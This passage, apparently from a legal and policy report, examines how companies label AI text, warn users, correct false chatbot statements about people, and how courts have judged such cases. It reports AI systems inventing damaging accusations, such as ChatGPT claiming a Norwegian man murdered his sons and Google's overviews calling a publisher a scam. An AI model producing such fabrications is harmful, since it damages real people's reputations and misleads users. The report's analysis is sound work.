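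A watermark like Anthropic's proves little about who wrote a text. It is a version of Google's SynthID, according to Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text*. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that the mark can appear on text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread, and can disappear if someone heavily rewrites Claude's text. Access to the detector is limited for now, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Marks AI-Generated Content*.

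Deployers have a separate duty to add visible labels to deepfakes and to AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. For example, a newspaper that posts an AI summary of a town council decision must label it, but a chatbot's news summary needs no label if only the person who asked can see it. Barnes & Thornburg's *Anthropic Is Now Watermarking Claude's Text* warns companies that the provider's hidden watermark does not replace their own disclosure.

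Publishers can leave out the label on such text if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The European Commission says the review must at least include checking the facts. A publisher can therefore either check the facts or add a label, and the label is much cheaper. The maximum fine for breaching Article 50 is again €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

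### China's labelling rules

China has required visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content since 1 September 2025. Under the rules, translated in AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), a chatbot company can put the visible label in the text itself or display it in the chat window. The accompanying standard, translated in Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling*, requires a written label to mention AI and say that the content is generated or synthesised. A small raised "AI" beside the text is also acceptable, and neither label has to mention errors.

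The Chinese rules are meant to keep the label attached when text moves elsewhere. Files that users download must contain it, and users who post generated text online must declare it. Social networks must check files for hidden labels and add a visible notice if they find one or suspect that AI generated the content. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that the Chinese company Zhipu's chatbot adds a disclaimer to text that users copy.

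| Rule for text | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|
| In the chat | Notice that the user is talking to an AI, unless obvious | Label in the text or constantly visible in the window |
| Hidden mark | Watermark, under the code of practice | Information in the file's metadata; watermark optional |
| Text published for others | Deployer labels text on matters of public interest | User declares it, and the platform adds a notice |
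| Main exemptions | No watermark for very short text, code, spellchecking or translation; no visible label for text a person has checked | No visible label if the user asks for this, but the provider must explain the user's duties and keep logs for six months |

### Why a label of origin says nothing about accuracy

Suppose the repairs chatbot correctly tells one customer that Weber renewed his licence and falsely tells another that the board suspended it. Both answers would carry the same label because the same software generated them. If a rival electrician made up the suspension and posted it himself, the post would have no label.

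*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline false.

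Labels make impersonation harder and help researchers trace generated text. But a label is no defence for harmful content, since the European Commission states that labelling should not influence the decision on whether the content is illegal.

### What the disclaimers say

Warnings that an answer may be wrong address the problem more directly, but they have become less specific. Wachter and colleagues recorded an early ChatGPT notice that it might produce inaccurate information about "people, places or facts". By 2025 the line under the chat box read "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." The newer version is easier to read, but users no longer learn from it that claims about people are a known weakness.

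The most informative warnings are often the hardest to find. In 2024 Google's Gemini had a short notice on its landing page and a much fuller one in its list of frequently asked questions, which few people are likely to read before asking Gemini a question. In the fuller notice, Google acknowledged that Gemini could make offensive statements and that the button for checking answers against Google Search could make mistakes, for instance by finding a page that actually contradicted the answer.

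A warning can also appear in the answer itself, next to the advice it concerns, but this has become rare in medicine. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested successive generations of models on 500 medical questions and found that the share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. Newer models make fewer medical errors, which may justify fewer warnings but hardly justifies removing almost all of them.

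Companies' advertising often contradicts their warnings. Wachter and colleagues note that Microsoft described its Bing chatbot as like a research assistant, while its disclaimer told users to double-check the facts before making decisions. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using it to talking to a PhD-level expert in any subject. EU consumer law prohibits misleading claims and omissions about a product's main characteristics, so a disclaimer in small print may not make up for an exaggerated advertisement.

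### Whether warnings change what people do

A notice that appears under every answer does not help readers decide which ones to check. Suppose 50 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are wrong. A reader who took the notice literally would have to check all 1,000. If the chatbot instead flagged 100 answers, including 35 of the wrong ones, the reader could find most of the errors with a tenth of the work. However, readers might trust the other 15 wrong answers more because they had no flag.

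Experiments suggest that specific warnings work better than general ones, though none works reliably:

- **General warnings.** Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, had 400 people answer logic questions or estimate quantities in pictures, first alone and then with a model's advice. Some saw a disclaimer with the advice, some saw uncertain passages highlighted, and some got advice that did not state the answer outright. These measures made people less likely to follow wrong advice, but generally did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.
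- **Doubt expressed in words.** In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues gave 404 people medical questions, with or without answers from an invented AI search engine. When the answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. People still accepted some wrong answers in both cases.
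- **Highlighted passages.** Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, asked people to research and compare products. Colour-coding the answers by the model's confidence substantially increased the rate at which people noticed wrong information, and their decisions improved.

Highlighting helps only if it marks the right passages. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues gave 30 programmers AI-written code. The programmers worked faster when the highlights marked the parts that a second model predicted they would change, but highlighting the parts to which the first model had assigned the lowest probability was no better than no highlighting. A low-probability word may only be an unusual way of saying something true, so a company can't adequately warn users just by highlighting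 such words.

A long answer can undo the benefit of a warning. *What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated models' accuracy, and that longer explanations increased their confidence even though the answers were no more accurate. Matching the wording to the model's own confidence reduced this overestimation.

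All of these were short experiments whose participants knew that researchers were studying their answers. Someone who sees the same line under a chat box every day will probably pay it less attention, an effect the European Commission calls "banner blindness". A company that wants to rely on warnings should therefore measure whether they lead its own users to check more answers.

### What outsiders can learn from system cards

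System cards grew out of *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), in which Mitchell, Wu and colleagues asked developers to publish a short document with each model. The document would state the model's intended uses and how well it performed in different conditions and for different groups of people. A homeowner will almost never read a system card, but a journalist, a claimant's lawyer or a business choosing a model can.

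Even a fairly detailed card is difficult to turn into an error rate. OpenAI reported that 4.5% of GPT-5's claims were incorrect and that its replies averaged 7.2 correct claims, which together imply about one false claim for every three replies. In the same card, OpenAI reported that 4.8% of replies, or about one in twenty, had at least one major factual error. Which rate a reader should use depends on whether small mistakes count.

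Both figures depend on an automated grader, and human reviewers agreed with it on only 75% of the claims they checked. OpenAI reported that the grader tended to be right when it and the reviewers disagreed, but outsiders can't verify this because the conversations are private. The figures are also weak evidence about the repairs website's chatbot, which has different instructions and documents.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored companies on how much they reveal about their models. The average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, partly because the researchers had made the criteria more demanding. Deployers may learn more from the documentation that Article 53 requires, but the public has no right to see most of it.

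An outsider could judge an error rate much better if the card gave the number of test questions, how the developer chose them, how many the model answered wrongly and how many it declined to answer. Developers could publish this information without revealing how they trained the model or what any user asked.

### Can a warning replace a safer design?

The legal argument for warnings is that they let users decide how much to rely on an answer. A lawyer who knows that a chatbot invents cases can look each one up, and may reasonably prefer a fast chatbot to a slower one that needs less checking. Warnings may also affect defamation claims, which require that a reasonable reader would take the answer as a statement of fact. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court counted ChatGPT's warnings in OpenAI's favour.

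That argument is much weaker when the harm falls on someone like Weber, who never saw the notice. The homeowner saw it, but he has little reason to spend an hour checking an electrician's licence when he can simply hire someone else. Volokh argues in *Large Libel Models?* that general disclaimers should not defeat a defamation claim, because a person who passes on a damaging rumour can be liable even after calling it a rumour. A warning is also evidence that the company could foresee false answers.

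Warnings do even less to protect users from toxic output than from false output. Telling the student that the chatbot may be offensive doesn't help him, because an insult hurts him as soon as he reads it, whereas he can check a factual claim before relying on it.

A warning may not excuse a company that could have removed the danger. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* prefers a reasonable safer design to a warning that leaves much of the risk. The preamble to the EU's new product liability directive likewise states that a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

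The safer design would cost the repairs website little. The site could have its chatbot discuss disciplinary records only when it has the licensing board's page for the right firm, and otherwise send the customer to the register. A warning that AI can make mistakes would cost even less, but it would be a poor reason to leave out a check that protects Weber. The same warning is easier to defend under advice on repainting a fence, because the remaining errors are expensive to remove and the customer can judge the advice before following it.

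## Handling complaints and correcting errors after release

Suppose the repairs website relied on the warning alone, and a customer tells Jonas Weber that its chatbot said he had lost his licence. Weber writes to the website and asks it to stop. The website, which previously knew only that chatbots sometimes make false statements, now knows about a specific one, and this can change its legal position considerably.

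### From complaint to correction

Weber has no account with the website, so the complaint form has to work for people who have never used the chatbot. It should have fields for his licence number, so that staff can tell which Weber he is, and, if he knows them, the question, the answer and the date. OpenAI follows a similar procedure, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), which summarises an inquiry by the federal privacy regulator and those of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta. The company first verifies that the information is about the person complaining, then checks whether the model produces it.

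The website shouldn't reject a complaint just because it can't reproduce the chatbot's answer. If the chatbot repeats the accusation one time in ten, a single attempt will miss it 90% of the time, and 20 attempts will all miss it about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). The website's conversation logs, if it keeps them, are better evidence.

Staff then assess the harm. A wrong telephone number can wait for a proper correction, but the website should block a statement about an invented licence suspension before looking for the cause. If the chatbot misread the page on Weber Electrical, the website has to repair its search. If the model made the suspension up, the website has to stop the chatbot from discussing licences without a page to support its answer.

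After the change, staff should repeat the original question, try several rewordings, and ask about other electricians called Weber in case the correction has affected answers about them. They should keep these questions in the set they run before every update, because a new model version can bring the error back.

The website's operator should tell Weber what it found and what it changed. If it can identify the customers who received the false answer, it should send them the correction too, since they may otherwise keep believing it. It should also record the complaint, the attempts to reproduce the answer, the model version, the correction and the dates, so that it can later prove that it acted.

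### Why nobody can simply delete the error

A language model doesn't store Weber's licence status in a single field that a clerk could correct in seconds, as a database might. OpenAI told the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its provincial counterparts that training adjusts billions of weights repeatedly, and that each adjustment depends on all the earlier ones. The influence of one document spreads through the weights, and there is no record of which document changed which weight.

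A hallucination may have no source document to remove from the training data. If no training text said that the board had suspended Weber, the model composed the claim from patterns it had learned about electricians, licensing boards and house fires. It needs those same patterns to answer other people's questions correctly.

### What companies do instead

| Measure | Who can use it | What it does for Weber | How it can fail |
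|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking a name | Provider or deployer | Stops every prompt or answer containing "Jonas Weber" | Also blocks true answers, and answers about everyone else with that name |
| Filtering a claim | Provider or deployer | Stops answers that connect Weber with a suspension | Misses a rewording such as "he was barred from working" |
| Correcting retrieved sources | Whoever runs the search | Gives the model the right page on Weber | Has no effect if the chatbot answers without searching or misreads the page |
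| Retraining | Provider | Trains a new model on cleaner text | Takes a long time, and the new model can invent the same claim |
| Model editing | Provider | Changes the weights that contribute most to the false answer | May not work for reworded questions, and may disturb other facts |

OpenAI may first try to correct an error by fine-tuning, a limited form of retraining. If that doesn't work, it adds the person's name or other verified details to a blocklist, and ChatGPT refuses to answer questions about that person. A block may suit someone who never wanted to appear in a chatbot's answers, but Weber needs customers to find him. It would stop the false accusation but also hide his business.

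Common names cause a further problem because OpenAI acts only if it can verify that the information relates uniquely to the person complaining. This protects other people called Jonas Weber from a block, but it can leave the one who complained with neither a correction nor a block. OpenAI gave the Canadian regulators no evidence of how often it can verify that the information is about the person complaining.

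OpenAI has since developed a more precise filter that blocks a single detail about a public figure and lets accurate information through. The regulators describe the filter only for public figures, although a private person such as a tradesman needs it at least as much.

After a correction request, OpenAI can also use another newer measure, steering ChatGPT towards searching the web whenever someone asks about the person concerned. The federal commissioner accepted this, combined with OpenAI's other measures, as an adequate way to correct outputs. It should work well for people with accurate web pages about them. It may work badly for someone like the court reporter in heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*, whom a chatbot falsely described as a criminal after mixing him up with the cases he had covered. A search for his name would probably find more of that coverage.

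Retraining helps future models more than the one that made the mistake. OpenAI says it now masks names, phone numbers and other personal details in much of its training text. This makes a model less likely to repeat gossip about Weber, but even a model trained on no information about him can still generate unfounded claims about him.

Model editing would be closer to a real correction. Sadeddine and colleagues describe research on locating "privacy neurons", the parts of a model that relate to personal data, and on changing individual facts stored in a model without damaging its other abilities. Because many facts share the same weights, engineers have to test an edit on much more than the statement they wanted to correct.

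Because the repairs website can't alter the model, its best option is to correct the information the search supplies and add a filter for the specific claim. It should block the name until both are working, then lift the block.

### Accuracy, rectification and erasure under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also applies in Norway. Article 5 requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay. Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected. Article 17 lets them demand erasure in some cases, such as when a company had no legal basis for using the data. It makes an exception where freedom of expression requires it. A company normally has one month to respond to a request. People can also claim compensation for damage caused by violations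 of the GDPR, including non-financial damage, so the GDPR offers Weber a possible remedy that the AI Act and the product liability directive don't.

Weber would first have to show that the false answer is personal data. Jansen argues in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (2026) that this depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional. On that view, the statement about his licence would fall under the GDPR, but a story in which he robs a bank might not. It is still disputed whether the model's weights also count as a copy of personal data. If they do, a right to erasure could extend to the model as well as its answers.

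It is also unclear how accurate a chatbot has to be. In *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), Maartje de Graaf, a lawyer at the Vienna privacy organisation noyb, argues that companies can't use a system to generate data about individuals if it can't produce accurate results. Taken literally, this would stop every current chatbot from discussing real people. The words "every reasonable step" suggest a less absolute duty, but a company that could block a known error and leaves it in place has hardly taken every reasonable step.

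Canada's federal law is more flexible because personal information only has to be as accurate as its purpose requires. The federal commissioner still found OpenAI in breach over GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, partly because the company had never measured the accuracy of the models' statements about people.

### The complaints against OpenAI

The first of noyb's complaints, from April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT repeatedly got wrong. OpenAI refused to rectify or erase the date, saying it could block the date only by blocking all information about him. The Austrian authority tried to arrange a settlement, then treated the case as one for Ireland, where OpenAI has its main EU establishment. The last entry in noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, is from January 2025, when the Irish authority moved the complaint to a complaint-handling unit. The case was still pending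 in December 2025.

The second complaint concerned a much more serious falsehood. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened, but ChatGPT had his home town and the number of his sons right, which made the story more believable. When he complained, OpenAI sent what noyb (2025) calls a template answer.

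In March 2025 noyb asked the Norwegian authority to fine OpenAI, order it to delete the output and fine-tune the model, and restrict its use of Holmen's data during the investigation. By then ChatGPT had stopped repeating the story, probably because it now searched the web, but the original conversation remained.

noyb tried to keep the case in Norway by arguing that OpenAI made its decisions in San Francisco and that its small Dublin office mainly handled sales. The Irish authority had nevertheless taken the lead by June 2025. In late November 2026, 20 months after the complaint, noyb still listed it as pending.

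Italy's data protection authority had moved faster. It opened its case in March 2023, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*, and temporarily restricted ChatGPT's use of personal data, partly because of inaccuracy. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered the company to run a six-month public information campaign.

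The Court of Rome suspended that decision in March 2025 and annulled it a year later. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) explains that the court ruled only on jurisdiction, not on whether OpenAI had broken the law. Ireland had recognised OpenAI's Irish company as its EU establishment in February 2024, nine months before the fine, so Italy should have handed the case over.

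According to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), the fine had been the only final GDPR decision of its kind in Europe. Even if it had survived, Weber could have learned little from it, because the breaches that ADVANT Nctm lists concern the legal basis for training, privacy notices, age checks, a data breach and a missing information campaign, not inaccuracy. All three disputes have ended up with, or should go to, the Irish authority, and none has produced a ruling on what a company must do about a false answer. For now, Weber would probably get help sooner from a company's own complaints desk than from a regulator.

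### Does a complaint create a duty to stop?

A complaint can make a company aware of a particular falsehood, which matters in American defamation law. Volokh tentatively argues that a company could be acting with actual malice if someone notifies it of a specific falsehood and it refuses to act. AI companies would then need a "notice-and-blocking" system, loosely modelled on the procedure for removing material that infringes copyright.

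A Jotwell review of Volokh's article adds that if public figures can win when a company fails to correct a false output after being notified, private people can too, and some might win without having complained first. Germany's autocomplete ruling imposed a similar duty to act after notice, and Robby Starbuck's notices to Google raise the same issue in the United States.

The main objection is that no company can block every version of a false claim. A copyright complaint usually identifies a file at a known address, but a chatbot writes a new sentence each time it repeats a claim. A filter might stop "Jonas Weber lost his licence" but miss the same claim in an answer to "Which electricians on Mill Road have been in trouble with the board?" The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada accepts that it may be almost impossible for OpenAI to guarantee that a proven falsehood will never return.

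This is a good reason not to make companies guarantee that a false statement will never reappear, but it doesn't excuse them from trying to prevent it. A company can easily stop its chatbot from repeating an invented quotation word for word, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* counts repetition after a warning among the strongest claims. If the company has blocked the obvious wordings, tested others and responded quickly to a second complaint, a repeat in wording it didn't foresee would be weak evidence of recklessness.

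A complaint can also be false. An electrician who really did lose his licence could demand that the chatbot stop mentioning it. The repairs website can check the register in a minute, but a general provider receives complaints about every kind of event. Blocking is often cheaper than investigating, particularly for smaller companies, which Volokh expects will struggle most with legal costs. A notice should therefore oblige a company to investigate promptly, and to block permanently only if the evidence supports the complaint.

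### What goes unseen

Holmen discovered the story about himself only because he asked. Most people never check what chatbots say about them, and the answers appear in private conversations. Suppose a chatbot gives 2,000 false answers about tradespeople, the person concerned finds out about one in 200, and half of those who find out complain. The company would receive five complaints. Nobody knows the real proportions, but a small number of complaints is poor evidence that a chatbot is accurate.

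The repairs website could look for errors itself by having software search its logs for answers that combine a tradesperson's name with words such as "suspended" or "convicted". Staff could then check those answers against the register. They would see far less of customers' conversations this way than if they read the logs at random.

The AI Act already requires providers of the most advanced models to report incidents, but only serious ones. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights. Once the high-risk rules apply, providers of high-risk systems will have to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days, or 10 if someone has died.

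If the study-help chatbot runs on an advanced model and its reply contributed to the student's death, the model's provider would have to report the incident. Weber could argue that a false answer breaches his right to data protection, but the website would not have to report it under these rules because its chatbot is not high-risk.

Risk assessments under the Digital Services Act may reveal broader patterns of error. In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). OpenAI then had four months to meet the Act's strictest duties. It could have to assess the risk of repeated false accusations against private people, but the assessment would not correct individual answers.

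Companies publish more about their tests than about the complaints they receive. On PersonQA, OpenAI's test of questions about people, the models it listed answered between 15.5% and 70% of questions correctly without web access. Some of the other responses may have been abstentions rather than errors. In a newer test on short biographies, GPT-5's reasoning version had a hallucination rate of 3.7% without web access and 1.0% with it. But such tests need people with established public facts to check against, and private individuals, such as electricians, seldom have many.

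OpenAI has promised the Canadian regulators quarterly progress reports, but it has not committed to publishing how many people ask for corrections, how many requests it accepts or how long people wait. Those figures would reveal no trade secrets, and without them outsiders can't tell whether the template answer Holmen received was an exception.

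## How courts have judged the measures companies take

A lawsuit can reveal how a company handled a complaint and what it did to prevent the error, but only if the case lasts long enough for both sides to produce evidence. How much a ruling establishes therefore depends on the stage of the case. On a *motion to dismiss*, an American judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and decides only whether they could support a claim. On a *motion for summary judgment*, which usually comes later, the judge looks at the evidence and decides whether a jury has anything to decide. A German court can grant an *interim injunction*, often based on sworn statements, which orders a company to stop doing something but awards no damages.

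### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters hosts American radio programmes about gun rights. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit filed by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C*, ChatGPT correctly summarised the passages Riehl pasted in. When he gave it a link to the whole document, it replied that it had no internet access. He kept asking, and it eventually produced a summary saying the lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl established within an hour and a half that the accusation was invented.

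OpenAI first asked the Georgia court to dismiss the case, arguing that Riehl had misused ChatGPT and that nobody had believed the accusation. Judge Tracie Cason refused in a one-page order, as Law360's *OpenAI Must Face Defamation Suit From Ga. Radio Host* reports. In May 2025, after both sides had submitted evidence, she granted OpenAI summary judgment on three grounds, each enough to end the case.

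The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as a statement of fact. ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't open the document and that its knowledge stopped at a date before the lawsuit began. AEI, an American think tank, notes that OpenAI's terms of use also told users that they "must evaluate Output for accuracy". Walters compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who says "I don't know if this is true or not, but …", according to Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025). Volokh makes a similar point about rumours.

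The ruling doesn't really answer the gossip argument, because Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT invents things and soon found out that it had done so here. The homeowner who asked about Jonas Weber knew neither of these things and hired someone else. Inforrm, a British media law blog, also doubts that courts will keep giving warnings this much weight as people come to trust AI more. If a warning protected the company whatever the reader believed, hardly anyone could sue over a hallucination.

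The second ground was that Walters had not shown negligence, and so could not show actual malice, which he had to prove as a public figure. The court's reasoning depended heavily on the evidence he did not offer. Georgia law required him to show what a reasonable publisher with the normal skill of its profession would have done, and he offered no evidence of this. He also did not rebut testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company's efforts were "industry-leading", so Cason had little basis for finding OpenAI careless. Lawyers nonetheless sometimes cite this ground as a finding that OpenAI took enough care. Gibson Dunn, which defended OpenAI, says its team showed that the company "leads the industry" in reducing hallucinations.

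Walters mainly argued that OpenAI should not have released ChatGPT at all, because it knew ChatGPT would sometimes make things up. Cason replied that this would be strict liability, since a developer would be liable for every error no matter how careful it had been. That part of the ruling seems right, and it doesn't depend on who the reader was or which expert testified.

The Georgia court's comparison of OpenAI with the rest of its industry is less convincing. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that a company as dominant as OpenAI essentially sets the standard by which courts will judge it. In *The T.J. Hooper*, tugboat owners lost even though they had followed the practice of most of their industry. By measuring OpenAI against its own industry, the Georgia court came close to giving it the deference that judges otherwise give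 mainly to doctors.

A better-prepared claimant could have proposed a specific precaution. ChatGPT declined to answer when Riehl first sent the link, then answered because he repeated the request. An expert could have testified about whether OpenAI was able to train the model to keep refusing, and how many useful answers users would have lost as a result.

The third ground concerned damages. Walters admitted that the answer had not harmed him. He had also never asked OpenAI to correct it, and Georgia requires such a request before a court can award punitive damages. Few future claimants will admit that they were not harmed. Cason's ruling also came from a trial court, so it does not bind other judges.

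### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

A year later, a German court took almost the opposite view of a company's responsibility for its AI. The judgment, LG München I (2026), concerns a Munich publishing house and its subsidiary. In January 2026, when users typed the name of the publisher's online shop into Google, it suggested adding the German word for "scam". The AI Overview for that search began with "Yes" and stated that the company was known for dubious practices, including subscription traps and frequent changes of name. It also advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. A second version, six days later, added that the company sent unexpected bills for services such as business listings after supposed telephone calls.

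Google's software had mixed up the publishers with other companies, as a chatbot might confuse Weber Electric with Weber Electrical. The first source it listed was a law firm's warning about one of those companies, and the warning did not mention the publishers.

The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address and referred them to an online form, which they filled in. On 10 February, a search still produced a similar text. Two weeks later, Google asked for more information. By the time of the judgment, the overview had changed and included a warning not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm.

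Google argued that it had only displayed other people's information, so it was liable only if someone alerted it to an obvious violation. The court disagreed, because the overview had its own wording and structure and contained accusations that appeared in none of the linked pages. The court treated the overview as Google's own statement, since Google offered the AI to its users and alone controlled the algorithms. Under the German rule for such statements, a court can order the speaker to stop without finding any fault, so it made no difference how much Google had invested in accuracy.

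Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The judges replied that a reader's ability to disprove a statement does not normally relieve the speaker of liability. They compared the overview to a newspaper headline, which many people read without reading the article. The overview made sense by itself and contained no sign that it might be unreliable, so readers had no reason to investigate. The court added that an overview would be much less useful if people had to check every link, which fits the browsing data that Chapekis and colleagues collected. A prominent warning inside the overview might have weakened the point that readers had no reason to investigate, but probably not the rest of the court's reasoning.

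The court denied Google both the Digital Services Act's protection for companies that merely store other people's content and the similar protection that German case law gives search engines. Earlier rulings had spared search engines from checking every page because nobody could use the internet without them and they have no contact with the pages' authors. People can do without AI Overviews, however, and Google can compare an overview with its sources without contacting anyone. The judges also worried that the publishers would be left unprotected, since they couldn't sue the linked websites over accusations those websites had never made.

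The court considered a milder rule that would require Google to check an overview only after a complaint. Google would have lost under that rule too, because it had received two complaints and still had not compared the text with its sources. The result therefore does not depend on the court's theory, which Vetrugno (2026) singles out in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* as the unusual part of the case.

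Some of the accusations, such as poor customer service, may have come from real customer reviews. Google still lost on these because it had turned them into statements of fact and could not show that they were true. A company can therefore lose in court even when its summary is faithful to its sources. The text had since changed, but this did not help Google because it had not given a binding promise to pay a penalty if the accusations returned, and it could not rule out that the software would produce them again.

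The court rejected part of the publishers' claim. It refused to ban the statement that they worked with a particular debt collector, because they had not shown that it was false and it was not damaging enough to shift the burden of proof to Google. It also refused to ban a conclusion that readers might draw but that appeared in neither overview. Google had to pay 80% of the court costs and faces fines of up to €250,000 for each breach of the order.

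The ruling is not final. *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026) reported on 12 June that Google would appeal. Google told Reuters that the case concerned "specific and narrow" errors (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*). The ruling also covers only an order to stop, not damages. To win damages under German law, the publishers would generally have to prove intent or negligence, so Google's precautions would matter again.

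### Three other German decisions

In September 2025 the Frankfurt Regional Court dismissed an application by doctors against an AI Overview about penis enlargement surgery. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* reports that the judges found the text as a whole "ultimately not false". The doctors had relied on competition law rather than the law of reputation. The court accepted that a false overview could unfairly obstruct businesses that depend on Google for visitors, which heise online's *Lawsuit against Google AI* describes as significant for other companies. The decision therefore does not help a company whose overview is false.

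The Hamburg Regional Court granted an interim order against xAI the same month. Grok had falsely posted on X that the campaign group Campact, which is funded by donations, received taxpayers' money. The court treated the post as xAI's own statement and banned xAI from repeating it. Attributing the statement to the company was easier than in Munich, because Grok posts under its own name on a public account and readers see no list of search results that the claim might have come from. As in Munich, the court did not have to decide whether the company had been careless.

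Google won the third case, LG Berlin II (2026), which was decided four days after the Munich ruling. A perfume company had complained that Google's AI recommended cheap imitations when users asked for them by the name of a famous scent. The court found no trademark infringement. A company infringes a trademark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication, and the court held that Google had only created the technical conditions for presenting other people's content.

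SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) argues that the Munich and Berlin rulings do not necessarily conflict. The Berlin texts stayed close to the search results and linked each statement to a result, while the Munich texts contained accusations that no source had made. The two courts also applied different laws. But the rulings are hard to reconcile on how much control Google had. The Munich judges held Google responsible because only Google could influence the algorithms, whereas the Berlin judges held that Google did not steer the content.

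The Berlin case is the best evidence so far that grounding can help a company that designs such a tool in court as well as in practice. But it is only one decision, about trademarks, and a company would be unwise to expect the same result when the summary accuses someone of fraud.

### Starbuck and Wolf River v. Google

The Delaware opinion in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (Adams, 2026) lists 22 answers that Starbuck says Google's AI gave between August and October 2025. They include accusations of sexual assault, a criminal record and a shooting. Google does not claim that any of them are true.

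Starbuck complained on X in December 2023 and February 2024 about Bard, an earlier Google chatbot. A Google employee tried to help him and then resigned. Starbuck's letters of 31 July and 12 August 2025 reached Google's legal department before any of the 22 answers appeared. He alleges that Google did nothing.

In July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case. Google had relied on *Walters* and on its warnings to users, but she declined to consider the warnings because she had no evidence of their wording or of who had seen them. The court in *Walters* had such evidence about OpenAI's warnings. She also noted that Delaware law doesn't require proof that a reader believed the accusation, so part of OpenAI's successful defence may not be available to Google.

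She did not know what the letters said, but held that they might eventually prove actual malice if they identified the false accusations and reached the people responsible, who could have acted but left the accusations in place. At trial, Starbuck would need clear and convincing evidence of the state of mind of particular people at Google, which is much harder than alleging it.

Some of his other evidence looks weak. He says Google's AI generated answers stating that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users, and that Google had deliberately engineered it to harm people whose politics its executives dislike. These answers could be hallucinations too. Adams called the theory of deliberate harm "sensational", and she let the allegations stand only because she could not rule them out before either side had produced evidence. Claims Journal says she put off deciding the new questions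 in the case.

For this motion, Google assumed that AI output can be defamatory, and none of its three arguments relied on Section 230. The court therefore did not decide whether AI output can be defamatory, whether Section 230 protects it, or whether Google's precautions were adequate. The ruling's practical lesson is that a company should be able to show what it did after each complaint. Starbuck can point to several requests for correction, whereas Walters never asked OpenAI for one.

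A similar suit in Minnesota may test the ordinary negligence standard. Wolf River Electric, a solar company, sued Google in 2025 over a false statement in an AI Overview that the state's attorney general was suing the company. He had sued other solar companies. Wolf River says that customers cancelled contracts after reading the statement, and it is seeking more than $100 million. If it can prove the cancellations were caused by the statement, it will have readers who believed the answer and a measurable loss, both of which Walters lacked. As of late 2025, no court had ruled on whether Google was at fault.

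Wolf River's position is also much closer to Weber's than Starbuck's is. If the court treats Wolf River as a private claimant, proof of negligence will be enough, and Google's warnings and checks against sources would matter as evidence of care.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

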